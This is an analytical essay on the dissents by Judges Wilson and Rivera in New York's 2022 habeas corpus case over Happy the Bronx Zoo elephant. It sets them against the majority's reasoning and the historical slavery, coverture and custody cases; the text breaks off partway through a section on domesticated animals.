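# The Wilson and Rivera dissents in the case of Happy the elephant

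## Happy's case and the majority's reasons for refusing the writ

Happy was an Asian elephant who lived at the Bronx Zoo in New York City from 1977 until her death in May 2026. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), an American organisation that litigates for animals' legal rights, petitioned for a writ of habeas corpus on her behalf. Habeas corpus is a court order that requires a captor to justify holding someone or release them. On 14 June 2022 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, refused the petition by five votes to two. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera each wrote a dissent. Wilson argued from the history of the writ as a remedy for unjust confinement, and Rivera from the right of an autonomous being not to be held without justification. *Happy the elephant is not a person, New York's highest court rules* (Fobar, 2022) described the case as having advanced further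 than any other animal rights case in American judicial history.

A dissent is an opinion by a judge who disagrees with the result. It binds no court and gains force only if later judges adopt its reasoning. The majority opinion, which Wilson and Rivera both argued against, is therefore the law in New York.

### Happy's life in captivity

Happy was born in the wild in about 1971, probably in Thailand. Traders captured her as a calf, and a safari park in California bought her for $800, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *The fight to free Happy*. The park named her and six other calves after the dwarfs in *Snow White*. In 1977 she and Grumpy, another of the seven, went to the Bronx Zoo. Visitors watched them from a monorail, and through the 1980s the zoo had its elephants give rides, perform tricks and compete in tug-of-war contests.

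The two lived together for 25 years. In the trial court's decision, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, Tuitt (2020) recounts that in 2002 the zoo put the pair in with two other elephants, Patty and Maxine, who attacked Grumpy. She never recovered from her injuries, and the zoo euthanised her. It then moved Happy away from the attackers and gave her a younger companion, Sammie. Sammie had severe liver disease, and the zoo euthanised her in 2006. The zoo then announced that it would acquire no more elephants, and Happy lived without a companion for her remaining twenty years.

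Zoo staff said that Happy could see, smell and touch the other elephants over a divider. The zoo's director blamed her separation on Happy's "history of not interacting well with other elephants". Joyce Poole, an elephant researcher who gave evidence for the NhRP, interpreted that history differently. She said that in forty years the zoo had offered Happy four companions, and that Happy had liked and lost two of them and been attacked by the other two.

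In 2005, before the lawsuit, researchers painted an X above Happy's eye, where she could see it only in a mirror. When she looked in one, she repeatedly touched the mark with her trunk. Psychologists treat this behavior as a sign of self-awareness because the animal has to recognize the body in the mirror as its own. Few species pass this test, and Happy was the first elephant to do so. The NhRP used the result in its case.

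The zoo euthanised Happy on 26 May 2026, at age 55. The Associated Press obituary *Happy the Elephant recognized herself in a mirror* (Peltz, 2026) reported that her kidney or liver function had begun to fail, and that an examination after death found arthritis and large, inoperable uterine tumours. Patty is now the last elephant on exhibit in the city. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which operates the zoo, called the litigation "frivolous" in its announcement, *At 55 years old, Happy was euthanized following hospice care* (2026), though several of the judges who heard the case had not considered it frivolous.

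### What the NhRP asked for

The NhRP wanted the court to order Happy's transfer to an elephant sanctuary. Two sanctuaries, one in Tennessee and a 2,300-acre one in California, had offered to take her for life at no cost to the zoo. The zoo's elephant exhibit covered a little over one acre. According to the NhRP, Happy had to take turns in it with the other elephants, spending most of her days in a small walled yard and her nights in that yard or in a barn.

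The petition did not claim that the zoo had broken any animal-care law. The NhRP told the trial court that compliance with those laws was irrelevant because holding Happy at all was wrong, whatever the conditions. To succeed, it needed a judge to rule that an elephant has a right to bodily liberty, though no statute grants one. A cruelty complaint would have depended instead on the facts of her care.

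To support its petition, the NhRP filed affidavits from five elephant scientists. They described elephants as autonomous, meaning that elephants direct their own behaviour through some internal cognitive process and do not merely respond by reflex. The zoo answered with affidavits from its own staff. Its chief veterinarian swore that Happy was healthy and well adapted to her surroundings, that even short moves within the zoo distressed her, and that a journey to California would put her long-term health at serious risk. Staff also complained that the NhRP's experts had written about elephants in general and hardly at all about Happy. That was a fair criticism of the initial affidavits, though one of the experts, Poole, later discussed videos of Happy and her history with the other animals. No court decided which side was right about Happy's welfare, because the zoo won dismissal by arguing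 that the petition failed as a matter of law.

The dispute depends on two legal ideas, the first of which is the writ of habeas corpus. A captive, or someone acting for the captive, petitions a judge, who can order the captor to appear and justify the detention. If the detention has no valid legal basis, the captive goes free. The captor can be the state or a private party, which is why the NhRP could take a zoo to court. A New York statute sets out the procedure and makes the writ available to a "person" illegally held, but it does not define "person". The substance of the writ comes from the common law, which judges make case by case, and the legislature cannot abolish or curtail the writ.

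A legal person is an entity the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. It need not be human; a company, for example, is a legal person. The NhRP asked for Happy to count as a legal person only so that she could hold one right, bodily liberty.

### The route to the Court of Appeals

The NhRP had first sought habeas corpus for chimpanzees, and all four regional departments of the Appellate Division, New York's mid-level appeals court, turned it down. In 2014 the Third Department held that a chimpanzee is not a "person" for habeas purposes because it cannot bear legal duties. In 2015 the Fourth Department refused on the narrower ground that the NhRP wanted the chimpanzee moved to a different facility, not released.

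In May 2018 the Court of Appeals declined to hear a further appeal for two of the chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, whose owners kept them in small cages, one in a warehouse and the other in a cement storefront. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that outcome because these were repeat petitions, but he wrote separately. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, Fahey (2018) stressed that refusing to hear an appeal does not decide its merits. He then criticized the lower courts for requiring the ability to bear duties. Infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, he pointed out, yet nobody doubts that a relative may seek the writ for them. Without that test, the lower courts' reasoning rested only on the premise that a chimpanzee is not human. He thought they had also misread the precedent on transfers, which in his view allowed habeas to move a captive to an institution of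 a different kind. He wanted courts to ask whether the animal has a right to liberty that the writ protects, but he left that question open, saying of a chimpanzee only that "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing".

Five months later the NhRP filed a petition for Happy in rural Orleans County. In November 2018 a judge there ordered the zoo to come to court and justify the confinement, which the NhRP says was the first such order for an elephant. The judge then sent the case to the Bronx. Justice Alison Tuitt of the Supreme Court, which is a trial court in New York, heard several days of argument and dismissed the petition in February 2020.

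Tuitt dismissed the petition with open regret. She called Happy "an intelligent, autonomous being" who "may be entitled to liberty", and found the arguments for moving her "extremely persuasive". But the Third Department had held that animals are not persons, and a trial judge has to follow the appellate courts. Her decision also lists many elephant abilities, from empathy to an awareness of death, as part of its summary of the NhRP's arguments. Her own conclusions about Happy's mind take up only a few sentences.

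On appeal, the New York Appellate Division confined the writ to human beings in a short opinion, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2020). It warned that calling other species "persons" would open "a labyrinth of questions that common-law processes are ill-equipped to answer". The Court of Appeals agreed to take the case in 2021 and heard argument in May 2022. Fahey had retired by then. The court's decision the following month could not be appealed to a higher court, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn’t a person, court rules*.

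### The majority opinion

Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote the majority opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* for herself and four colleagues. She accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve care and compassion, but argued that neither point is relevant to who may use the writ.

The majority reasoned that a habeas court decides whether a confinement is contrary to law, so there must first be a right to liberty for the confinement to violate. Human beings have that right, DiFiore wrote, "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". In her view, the right does not depend on intelligence or self-awareness, so having those qualities cannot give it to an elephant. New York law contains no such right for animals. One statute makes the state the owner of wildlife that nobody lawfully holds in private, and another defines "animal"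 as every living creature except a human being. She granted that judges had used the writ flexibly for people whose rights the law had not yet acknowledged, including enslaved people. But she thought that history concerned only human liberty, and she called the analogy to an elephant "an odious comparison with concerning implications".

A rule that limits the right to humans can look arbitrary, but it has the large advantage that nobody has to pass a test to qualify. A newborn child and a man with advanced dementia hold the right in full. Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University who filed a brief on the zoo's side, warned in *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2022) that basing legal personhood on cognitive capacity would endanger people with significant cognitive limitations, since some animals would score higher than they do. DiFiore likewise thought that letting judges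 interpret the science to decide who deserves liberty would have perilous consequences well beyond elephants.

Precedent also supported DiFiore's position. No court in New York or any other state had ever held that the writ applies to an animal, and courts in Connecticut and Massachusetts had recently rejected the same kind of petition. The lack of precedent matters especially in a common-law court, because the common law is supposed to grow by small steps from decided cases. DiFiore thought granting the writ would be a sweeping declaration of animal personhood with no support.

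The majority also linked rights to duties. On this view, legal persons can be held to account as well as protected, and animals can never be held to account. The obvious problem, as Fahey had said, is that infants can't be either. Cupp's answer was that accountability is a norm of the human community as a whole, not a test for each member, so children and people with cognitive disabilities hold their rights as members of that community. DiFiore argued much the same, writing that the human species has the capacity for legal responsibility, while animals lack it both "individually" and "collectively". This version of the argument meets the objection about infants, but it relies on species membership, as her first argument does.

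The NhRP had cited corporations as proof that a legal person need not be human. DiFiore thought this a poor comparison because humans act through corporations, and corporations bear duties in exchange for their rights. Courts have also refused habeas corpus to corporations, which nobody can hold in custody, so even a non-human that the law accepts as a person does not get this remedy.

DiFiore's next argument would stand even if an elephant could be a person. In New York the writ generally succeeds only where the captive is entitled to immediate release. The NhRP conceded that Happy could not safely walk the streets or return to the wild, and asked for her to be moved to a sanctuary, which DiFiore described as another confinement "of slightly different form". She concluded that the writ did not fit the request, and that the request amounted to an admission that Happy had no right to be at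 liberty. The Fourth Department had relied on the same ground in 2015, but Fahey believed the lower courts had the precedent backwards on this point.

The majority also considered the consequences of ruling for Happy. No one had shown that the zoo was breaking the law, so such a ruling would mean that a lawful way of keeping an animal can still violate its liberty. DiFiore saw no principle that would confine the ruling to elephants in zoos. She asked about dolphins and dogs, and about cows, pigs and chickens, which farmers routinely keep in far tighter confinement than Happy's. The ruling would call farming, medical research, service animals and pet ownership into question, and owners would have to defend themselves in court. She worried that judges would have no agreed way to decide which species qualify, who may sue for them, or when a confinement is unjust. She said neither dissent supplied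 a standard. In her view, if judges weighed the value of a captivity against the value of ending it, they would be deciding where they personally thought the animal would be better off instead of whether its confinement was legal, and "autonomy", left undefined, might cover a vast number of species.

For these reasons, DiFiore looked to the legislature. New York punishes cruelty and neglect, requires veterinarians to report suspected abuse, allows trusts for the care of pets and lets divorce courts consider a pet's best interests. It also largely bans the ivory trade, and a 2017 act prohibits the use of elephants in entertainment but exempts accredited zoos and wildlife sanctuaries. That exemption is perhaps the strongest fact in the majority's favour, since it means that lawmakers had considered the welfare of captive elephants only a few years earlier and had chosen not to restrict places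 like the Bronx Zoo. DiFiore acknowledged that judges, not legislators, ultimately define the scope of the common-law writ, but she read the statutes as evidence of a settled view that animals have no right to liberty for it to protect.

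## Judge Wilson: habeas corpus as a remedy for unjust confinement

Rowan Wilson's dissent is 70 pages long, about four times the length of the majority opinion. Wilson, who has since become the court's chief judge, later discussed his reasons with law students at New York University, according to Scienceline's *Does the Constitution protect an elephant from unlawful detention* (2024). He thought the majority had answered the wrong question. In his view, because the zoo had won dismissal before any court tested the evidence, the Court of Appeals only had to decide whether an elephant's captivity could ever be "so cruel, so antithetical to the essence of an elephant" that a judge may review it by habeas corpus. Wilson concluded that it could, mainly because of how earlier judges had used the writ.

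### Rights without personhood or duties

DiFiore had held that Happy was not a "person". Wilson thought it irrelevant that she was an elephant. He noted that the word "person" in New York's habeas statute could not limit the writ, since the majority accepted that the statute governs only procedure. The majority had also cited laws that let people own animals. Wilson answered that courts had issued the writ for human beings whom the law treated as property, so ownership could not rule it out.

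Wilson drew on Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, to answer the claim that animals have no rights because they bear no duties. Hohfeld argued in 1913 that a right and a duty are the same relation described from each party's side. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off it. X can have this right without owing a duty in return. Wilson reasoned that when Congress forbids people to capture or kill bald eagles, eagles have a right not to be captured or killed.

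Infants and profoundly disabled adults hold rights without bearing duties. The majority answered that they belong to a species that can bear duties. Wilson thought this answer failed if it rested on social contract theory, which does not let some members of a species bind others without their consent. He wrote that society gives children rights "simply because we, as a society, want to" and can do the same for an elephant.

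I find the eagle example weaker than the one about infants.

Under Hohfeld's scheme, a duty creates a right only in the party to whom it is owed. A hunter may owe the duty not to shoot an eagle to the public rather than to the eagle, much as the owner of a historic building owes the public a duty not to demolish it. Wilson did have some evidence that cruelty laws give animals rights, since an Arkansas court in 1881 read that state's law as protecting "abstract rights in all that animate creation". He also conceded that animals' capacity to hold rights does not settle whether judges should grant them.

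### The slavery, marriage and custody cases

Wilson relied mostly on two historians for the English history. Paul Halliday had examined the habeas writs that King's Bench, England's highest common law court, issued in every fourth year from 1502 to 1798. Elizabeth Foyster had studied the confinement of married women in the eighteenth century.

The best known of the cases is *Somerset* (1772). Charles Steuart had bought James Somerset in Virginia and taken him to England, where Somerset ran away. Steuart had him seized and put on a ship for Jamaica to be sold. Three abolitionists petitioned for habeas corpus, and Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ordered Somerset's release.

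New York's own case began in 1852, when Juliet Lemmon stopped there on her way from Virginia to Texas with eight people she held as slaves. Louis Napoleon, a free Black New Yorker, petitioned on their behalf, and Judge Elijah Paine freed all eight. The Court of Appeals, which later heard Happy's case, upheld his decision in 1860. That was three years after *Dred Scott*, in which the US Supreme Court held that people of African descent were not citizens and refused to free a man whose owners had taken him to a free state. Wilson pointed out that DiFiore herself had recently praised Paine as "courageous" and "heroic".

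The next examples involve wives. Under coverture, a husband's legal existence absorbed his wife's, and the law let him restrain her. Michael Lister kidnapped his estranged wife, Lady Rawlinson, as she left church, after she had refused to give him more money. Thomas Taylor allegedly shut his wife Jane in their house for three months, with the back door nailed up and the windows boarded, and she passed letters out through a hole in a window. Deborah D'Vebre's husband put her in a private madhouse, where a doctor found no reason to keep her. Habeas corpus freed all three women. Foyster found that such stories, told in court, added to the public alarm that led to a 1774 act regulating madhouses.

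In the children's cases, judges used the writ to move a captive. Frances Howland was ten in 1724, when King's Bench took her from a woman named Mary Johnson and gave her to an uncle who claimed guardianship under her father's will, though she was "very unwilling" to go. Anne Bissell was six in 1774. Her father had mistreated her mother and gone bankrupt, and her mother had fled with her. Mansfield acknowledged that the father had the natural right to custody, but resolved to do "what shall appear best for the child" and sent Anne to a school where both parents could visit.

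Wilson drew four lessons from this record:

- A court may use the writ against a confinement that positive law (the rules in force at the time) makes lawful, if it is unjust in the particular case.
- The writ is open to captives whom the law treats as chattel, and to people with negligible rights and no independent legal existence.
- Judges may properly use it to challenge laws and norms that have become outdated or ethically doubtful.
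- It can move a captive from a harsh custody to a milder one.

The custody cases support the point about transfer, and New York courts also used the writ to reassign children in the nineteenth century. DiFiore cited modern prisoner cases for the contrary rule and did not discuss the cases involving children.

### Did the judges override the law?

The claim that judges freed people whom positive law allowed others to confine is much harder to support, even on Wilson's own account. In *Somerset*, Mansfield ruled against the captor, Steuart, because his reply to the writ gave insufficient grounds for the confinement. It stated only that Somerset had left and refused to serve, and that Steuart had kept him for sale abroad. Mansfield called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", which implies that a statute could have supported it. The law professor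 Jessica Eisen argues in *Litigating Animal Captivity* that the writ would not have issued if English legislation had authorised Somerset's enslavement. Wiecek (1974) argues that the judgment technically settled only that a master could not remove a slave from England by force, and that the slave could get habeas corpus to stop him. Wiecek also calls the case a significant expansion of the writ, which supports Wilson's claim that the writ is flexible.

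In *Lemmon*, a New York statute freed slaves whose owners brought them into the state voluntarily. Paine added that nobody can own a slave under the law of nature, and Wilson stressed that reason. But the leading Court of Appeals opinion that Wilson quotes repeated Mansfield's rule that only positive law can sustain slavery, and New York's positive law favored the captives. The judges defied Virginia's law and, on Wilson's reading, *Dred Scott*.

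Lady Rawlinson's case is even weaker support for Wilson. King's Bench agreed with Lister that a husband had coercive power over his wife, but freed her because the couple had made a deed of separation. A Maine court that Wilson quotes likewise said in 1877 that a wife could have the writ "if unlawfully restrained". Anne Bissell's case comes closest to the precedent he needs, because the common law favoured her father but Mansfield sent her elsewhere for her own good.

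Elsewhere in the dissent, Wilson puts the claim more carefully, writing that courts have used the writ even where the captor has legal rights "authorizing such captivities in general". The cases support that, since a man did not win simply by proving that he was a husband or a father. But the judges usually found some legal fault in the particular captivity, such as the missing statute or the deed, and the NhRP had not alleged that the zoo broke any animal-care law. Wilson would let severe suffering count as the fault, which extends the writ further than most of the cases he cites.

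The Michigan Court of Appeals raised a different objection in October 2025, when it refused habeas corpus for seven chimpanzees at a private zoo. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025) said that enslaved people and wives had always been persons in law, and that slavery was an atrocity because "the law permitted persons to be treated as property". Even the US Constitution referred to enslaved people as "other Persons" in its formula for dividing seats in the House of Representatives. On this account, the analogy fails because the writ protects a class that already included the captives in the old cases but has never included animals. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, classed animals as property.

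Ackerman added in a footnote that the NhRP's main authority on women was Wilson's dissent, which says that wives and children were not chattel. The footnote is a little unfair, because Wilson's point was that coverture left a wife with no separate legal existence, and he too was quoting Blackstone. The main objection, that every captive in Wilson's cases was human, has more force. The cases cannot show what the judges would have done for a nonhuman captive. Wilson replied to the majority that a case cannot settle an issue nobody raised in it. By that reasoning, DiFiore cannot use the old cases against Happy, but Wilson is also limited in how far he can use them as precedent for her.

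Writing before the ruling, in criticism of the NhRP's founding president, Steven Wise, Eisen argues more broadly that advocates exaggerate the writ's achievements. In her account, it tests whether a detention is illegal, not whether it is unjust, and leaves lawful systems of confinement in place. She cites Guantánamo Bay, where the US Supreme Court allowed detainees to seek the writ but an appeals court then sided with the government in every habeas claim the government contested. Habeas courts also built race and citizenship into the rules on when detention was lawful, according to *The Myth of the Great Writ*. One of Wilson's own examples fits this history, since Mansfield explained that he had issued earlier writs for enslaved men in the navy so that they could go back to their masters.

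Wilson claimed less for the writ than did the advocates Eisen had in mind. He wrote that *Somerset* freed one man and that no rush of petitions followed. He valued the writ partly because a hearing publicises abuses, and Eisen sees promise in it for animals for the same reason. They disagree about injustice and illegality, and the slavery cases support Eisen on that point.

### New knowledge and the judge's role

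Even if judges may extend the writ, they need a reason to do so now. Wilson found one in evidence about elephants that eighteenth-century judges did not have. In 1957 researchers at a German zoo reported that elephants could tell visual patterns and sounds apart and remember the differences a year later. Field studies described mothers standing guard for days over dead calves. About a decade before the ruling, scientists found that elephants could use tools to solve problems, and Happy's mirror test had suggested that she was self-aware.

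Attitudes toward animals had also changed. New York passed the first state law against animal cruelty in 1828, but courts mostly read the early cruelty laws as protecting owners and the public peace. After the Civil War they began to treat the animal's suffering as a wrong in itself. In 2022 the Ringling circus announced that it would return without animals.

Wilson thought judges should act on such changes without waiting for the legislature, as his own court had often done. His main example was *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Under the old rule, someone hurt by a defective product could sue the manufacturer only if they had a contract with it. Courts had made exceptions for inherently dangerous things such as poisons and explosives. Judge Benjamin Cardozo drew a wider principle from those exceptions, that manufacturers must take care in making anything that will endanger life if made carelessly,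 if they know that people other than the buyer will use it. He applied this principle to cars, writing that precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern conditions.

Cardozo, however, had a line of exceptions to build on. Wilson had no earlier American case about an animal. His nearest equivalent is the history of slaves, wives and children, so the comparison with *MacPherson* depends on the strength of that history. DiFiore called the proposed step sweeping, and Wilson replied that a hearing for a single elephant was "about as incremental as one can get".

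### Wilson's test

Wilson's procedure has two stages. The petitioner must first make a prima facie case by presenting facts that, if true, would justify a full hearing. At this stage the judge accepts the petitioner's evidence and draws every reasonable inference in the captive's favour. The judge considers what the evidence shows about the captive, and then about the confinement.

Wilson thought Happy easily met the test. The experts described elephants as a wild, highly social species with complex mental abilities, active for more than 20 hours a day. Happy lived alone on about an acre. Videos showed her doing only five things, two of which, dusting herself and eating grass, were normal. Wilson also said that Happy knew Grumpy had died and was aware of being alone. The rules for a motion to dismiss allowed him to draw those inferences, but no court had found them to be facts.

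At the full hearing, a trial judge would resolve the conflicting evidence and then weigh the value of keeping Happy confined against the value of releasing her. The value of confinement includes any benefit to Happy, such as good medical care, as well as to the zoo and society. Wilson would have sent the case back for this hearing because the trial court had dismissed the petition without deciding the disputed facts, and an appeals court does not find facts. He wrote that the zoo had raised "substantial arguments" that a move would harm her. Rivera would have granted the writ outright.

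Wilson described the value of Happy's captivity to the zoo and society as "low or nonexistent", given that the zoo was ending its elephant programme. But he left open whether she would be better off in a sanctuary, so a commentator in National Review was half right to think he had little doubt how the hearing should end.

Wilson also used the first stage to answer the majority's fear of endless petitions. He argued that a petition for a dog would fail because generations of selective breeding have suited domestic animals to living with people. An ant would be entitled to a hearing if its petition made the same showing as Happy's, but present knowledge does not support such a showing. Even other elephants might lose at the full hearing, such as those living with other elephants at San Diego's 1,800-acre safari park.

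The test is weakest in its exclusion of domestic animals. In *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny 2022*, Wills (2023), a legal academic who had joined a brief for Happy, objects that these animals may need to live with people, but some forms of captivity still stop them from using their capacities. Wills adds that, on Wilson's own account, the writ can move a captive to a milder confinement. A petition for a crated pig could seek that without seeking life in the wild. New York farm groups had even argued, in a brief supporting the zoo, that pigs and chickens are self-aware and autonomous. Wills would still accept the exclusion for tactical reasons, because it may reassure judges. A law professor who also filed a brief for Happy conceded in Justia Verdict that the slippery-slope worry has real force.

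DiFiore also attacked the second stage, calling it a "morass" of case-by-case inquiries that would depend on a judge's subjective values. Wilson largely accepted the description. In his twelfth footnote he wrote that King's Bench had decided its writs by "a subjective, amorphous and evolving normative process", and that balancing interests is "the bread and butter of what courts do". He added that judges ask where a child would be better off in every custody dispute.

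Wilson would count the captor's interests as well as the captive's, whereas a custody judge looks to the child's. Mansfield did not weigh Steuart's loss in *Somerset* either. According to the report that Wiecek treats as authoritative, Mansfield discharged Somerset "[w]hatever inconveniences, therefore, may follow from a decision". People who favour animal rights also have reason to dislike the balancing. Wills warns that judges have long given human interests far more weight than those of animals, as when they apply laws against "unnecessary" suffering.

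### The comparison with oppressed people

DiFiore's sharpest criticism was that likening an elephant to enslaved people and abused women and children was "an odious comparison". Wilson had anticipated this objection, and he opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Protests by African American ministers forced his release, and he killed himself some years later. The zoo apologised while Happy's case was pending. Wilson wrote that Benga was unquestionably human and Happy was not, but that both had suffered greatly from a confinement that broke no statute and did society little or no good.

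Later in his dissent, Wilson devoted several pages to the harm done by comparing animals with enslaved people. White people justified slavery by likening Africans to animals. Animal advocates have since likened captivity to slavery, and Wilson thought this trivialised slavery and could dehumanise people further. He cited People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which had once displayed a photograph of a lynched Black man beside one of a cow at slaughter and ended a campaign in 2005 after criticism of this kind. He saw this harm as a reason to drop the question of animal "personhood" and state plainly that animals are not humans.

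Rivera replied to the majority that nobody was equating enslaved people, women or people with cognitive disabilities with elephants. The dissents, she wrote, were pointing to the "historical truth" that the writ was available to people even when the law denied their humanity. The Justia Verdict column defends the comparison more boldly, as a way to create empathy for animals without belittling anyone, and notes that Wilson is African American and Rivera is a woman.

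Rivera's distinction between comparing captives and describing the writ is sound, but Wilson does not always keep to it. He sets Benga's captivity beside Happy's in his opening pages, and near the end he likens her evidence to what "abused women and children and enslaved persons" had once shown the courts. That sentence compares the captives' situations as well as the reach of the writ, and DiFiore quoted from it. Wilson could have relied more on Anne Bissell's case, in which a judge set aside a recognised legal right for the captive's own good and moved her to a different custody. That is closer to what the NhRP wanted for Happy than anything in *Somerset* or *Lemmon*.

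## Judge Rivera: autonomy and wrongful captivity

Rivera agreed with Wilson about the history of the writ, but she built a different argument on it. Wilson asked whether Happy's confinement might be cruel enough for a judge to intervene. Rivera thought that holding an autonomous animal was already a wrong unless the captor could justify it. Her reasoning has three premises:

1. Courts have granted habeas corpus to humans who lacked full rights and duties in law, so a captive does not need full legal standing to use it.
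2. Some animals, including elephants, are autonomous.
3. Captivity without justification harms an autonomous being, however well its captor looks after it.

She concluded that the writ is open to "any other autonomous being, regardless of species".

The word "other" implies that the humans in the old cases were entitled to the writ because they were autonomous. But they were also all human, and the cases do not show which fact mattered. Autonomy cannot be the only ground for the writ, because courts have issued it for small children. Rivera noted that the law protects minors and people with certain cognitive disabilities who cannot exercise rights or bear duties. Her argument works if autonomy is a sufficient but not necessary ground for liberty, though she did not say what the ground is for an infant.

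### Standing Bear, Guantánamo and the corporation

Like Wilson, Rivera cited *Somerset*, *Lemmon* and the wives confined under coverture. She also relied on the case of Standing Bear, a Ponca leader whom the US Army arrested in 1879 after he and others tried to return to their homeland. The federal government argued that Native Americans were not "persons" in law and so could not seek habeas corpus. A federal judge in Nebraska rejected that argument and freed Standing Bear and the others.

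In Standing Bear's case, the captor raised the same objection that the zoo raised against Happy, and lost. But the judge ruled for Standing Bear by finding that he was a person under the federal habeas statute. The judge did not hold that a nonperson may have the writ, so the zoo could have cited the case too.

In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay seek habeas corpus. Rivera cited the decision when discussing those prisoners, whom the government classed as enemy combatants, and residents of Puerto Rico, who are US citizens without the full rights of citizens in a state. She quoted the Court's remark that the Constitution applies in US territories with a force "not contingent upon acts of legislative grace". This remark supports her view that some liberties do not depend on a legislature. The decision gives less support to her argument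 about animals, because the dispute concerned the prisoners' location and status, and nobody doubted that they were persons.

Rivera also compared animals with corporations, an analogy that does not involve oppressed groups. She argued that if the law can give rights to a company, which has no body, it can let an animal that has one challenge its captivity. DiFiore had pointed out that courts refuse habeas corpus to corporations. Rivera replied that this is only because nobody can lock up a corporation, whereas an elephant can be locked up. That is a good answer on habeas, but it does not address DiFiore's other point, that humans act through corporations and corporations take on duties in return for their rights. Prall (2025), in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, adds that corporations do not hold basic rights as humans do. The comparison establishes that a rights-holder need not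 be human, but it does little to show which rights an elephant should have.

### The circularity charge

The majority had said that humans have a right to liberty because they are humans with liberty rights "recognized by law". Rivera called this "question begging in its purest form". The court had to decide whether the common law should recognise such a right for an elephant, and it could not settle this by pointing out that the law had not yet done so. She noted that humans are animals too, and that the majority never explained why humans may use the writ when other animals may not. She added that if captives needed a recognised right to liberty before they could petition, the court could not have freed the people in *Lemmon*.

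Comstock, Donaldson and colleagues (2021) had made a fuller version of this argument to the court on Happy's behalf in *Brief of Amici Curiae Philosophers*. The fourteen philosophers argued that species is one of several levels of biological classification, and that no set of traits belongs to all humans and only to humans. Anyone who defends a humans-only rule therefore ends up citing something else, such as rationality or membership of a community. They held that this other feature is what matters morally, and that it will either exclude some humans or include some animals.

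The charge of circularity is fair to DiFiore's sentence but not to her whole opinion. She also argued, without circularity, that courts could not apply an intelligence test to humans, that a ruling for Happy would unsettle farming and research, and that the question belonged to the legislature. She objected that neither dissent identified a "recognizable source" for an elephant's right to liberty.

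Rivera answered that this right comes from "the sanctity of the body and the life of autonomous beings", so no statute has to create it. A legislature may add to an animal's protections against cruelty, but it may not limit a right that comes from autonomy. It can make rules of conduct and confine those who break them, but Happy, who had "done nothing but be born an elephant", had broken none.

This goes further than anything in Wilson's dissent. New York's 2017 elephant act exempts accredited zoos, and on Rivera's view that exemption could not defeat Happy's claim. Her view has little legal support. Under New York precedent, the legislature cannot curtail the writ, but the writ is a remedy, and the legislature may still be able to define the liberty it protects. Even in *Somerset*, Mansfield accepted that positive law could support slavery. Rivera was appealing to something like a natural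 right, and she does not explain what would make it binding on lawmakers.

### The evidence that Happy was autonomous

Rivera took her definition of autonomy from the affidavit of Joyce Poole, who had studied elephants in the field for more than forty years. The organisation that runs the Bronx Zoo had honoured or funded Poole's work under its former name, the New York Zoological Society. Poole defined autonomy as "self-determined behaviour that is based on freedom of choice", directed by an internal process that observers cannot see.

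Nobody can observe that process, so Poole inferred it from behaviour and anatomy. Elephants help calves out of ditches with steep banks and feed companions that cannot use their trunks. Researchers have seen an elephant wince as another reached towards a live wire. Elephants also stand guard over their dead and cover the bodies with soil and plants. Poole also reported that human and elephant brains are alike in areas linked to autonomy and self-awareness.

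The zoo did not contest this account of elephants. Its evidence was about veterinary care and the danger of moving Happy. Rivera thought this did not answer the NhRP's complaint, which was that the zoo held Happy at all, not that it neglected her. "A gilded cage is still a cage," she wrote. A healthy, well-fed prisoner whom the state has no reason to hold is still entitled to go free.

Rivera treated Happy's autonomy as settled because the trial judge, Alison Tuitt, had found it and the intermediate appeals court had not disturbed the finding. New York's Court of Appeals does not review findings of fact that the record supports. Rivera had a basis for relying on Tuitt, who had called Happy autonomous in her own conclusions. But Tuitt had heard argument on a motion to dismiss and had not held a trial on the evidence. Rivera also quoted as findings a long list of abilities, including teaching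 and planning, from Tuitt's summary of the NhRP's case.

### Where autonomy begins

The status of that list matters because Rivera relied on it to answer the majority's main criticism. DiFiore wrote that Rivera had left "autonomy" undefined and that the term could cover a vast number of species. The first claim is wrong, since Rivera had quoted Poole's definition, but the second is much harder to answer because many animals do more than react by reflex. The farm groups that supported the zoo had told the court that pigs and chickens are autonomous.

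Rivera replied in her fifth footnote that the majority had overlooked the trial court's "explicit examples" of the abilities that are enough for a right to liberty. She said that what the majority called standardless was "merely a standard with which it disagrees".

Judge Rivera's list of abilities is enough to decide Happy's case, because an animal with all of them qualifies, and common-law judges often decide a clear case before they know where the boundary lies. But the list doesn't set a threshold. It leaves open whether an animal with half of the abilities would qualify, and how much teaching or planning is enough. The list also can't define autonomy, because autonomy is the first item on it.

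Rivera came closer to a usable threshold earlier in her dissent, where she described the animals she had in mind as having advanced cognitive skills, self-determined behaviour, an awareness of death and a capacity to grieve. She did not say whether these traits were requirements or only a description. If all four were required, far fewer species would qualify than under Poole's definition.

The philosophers who supported Happy faced the same problem. Comstock and colleagues rejected the traditional conception of autonomy, which requires abstract reflection on principles, because by that measure humans rarely act autonomously and young children never do. They preferred to call an act autonomous if the individual starts it intentionally, with adequate information and free of controlling influences. But they conceded that no minimum set of capacities draws a definite line between persons and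 non-persons. Prall would ground animals' basic rights in sentience, the capacity for good and bad experience, which avoids ranking animals by intelligence but extends rights to far more of them.

### Domesticated animals

Rivera tried to limit the consequences by setting domesticated animals apart. Dogs, cats, horses, chickens and hamsters, she wrote, now live "at times comfortably" among people, because humans have bred them for it over thousands of years. Elephants have not evolved to live with humans.

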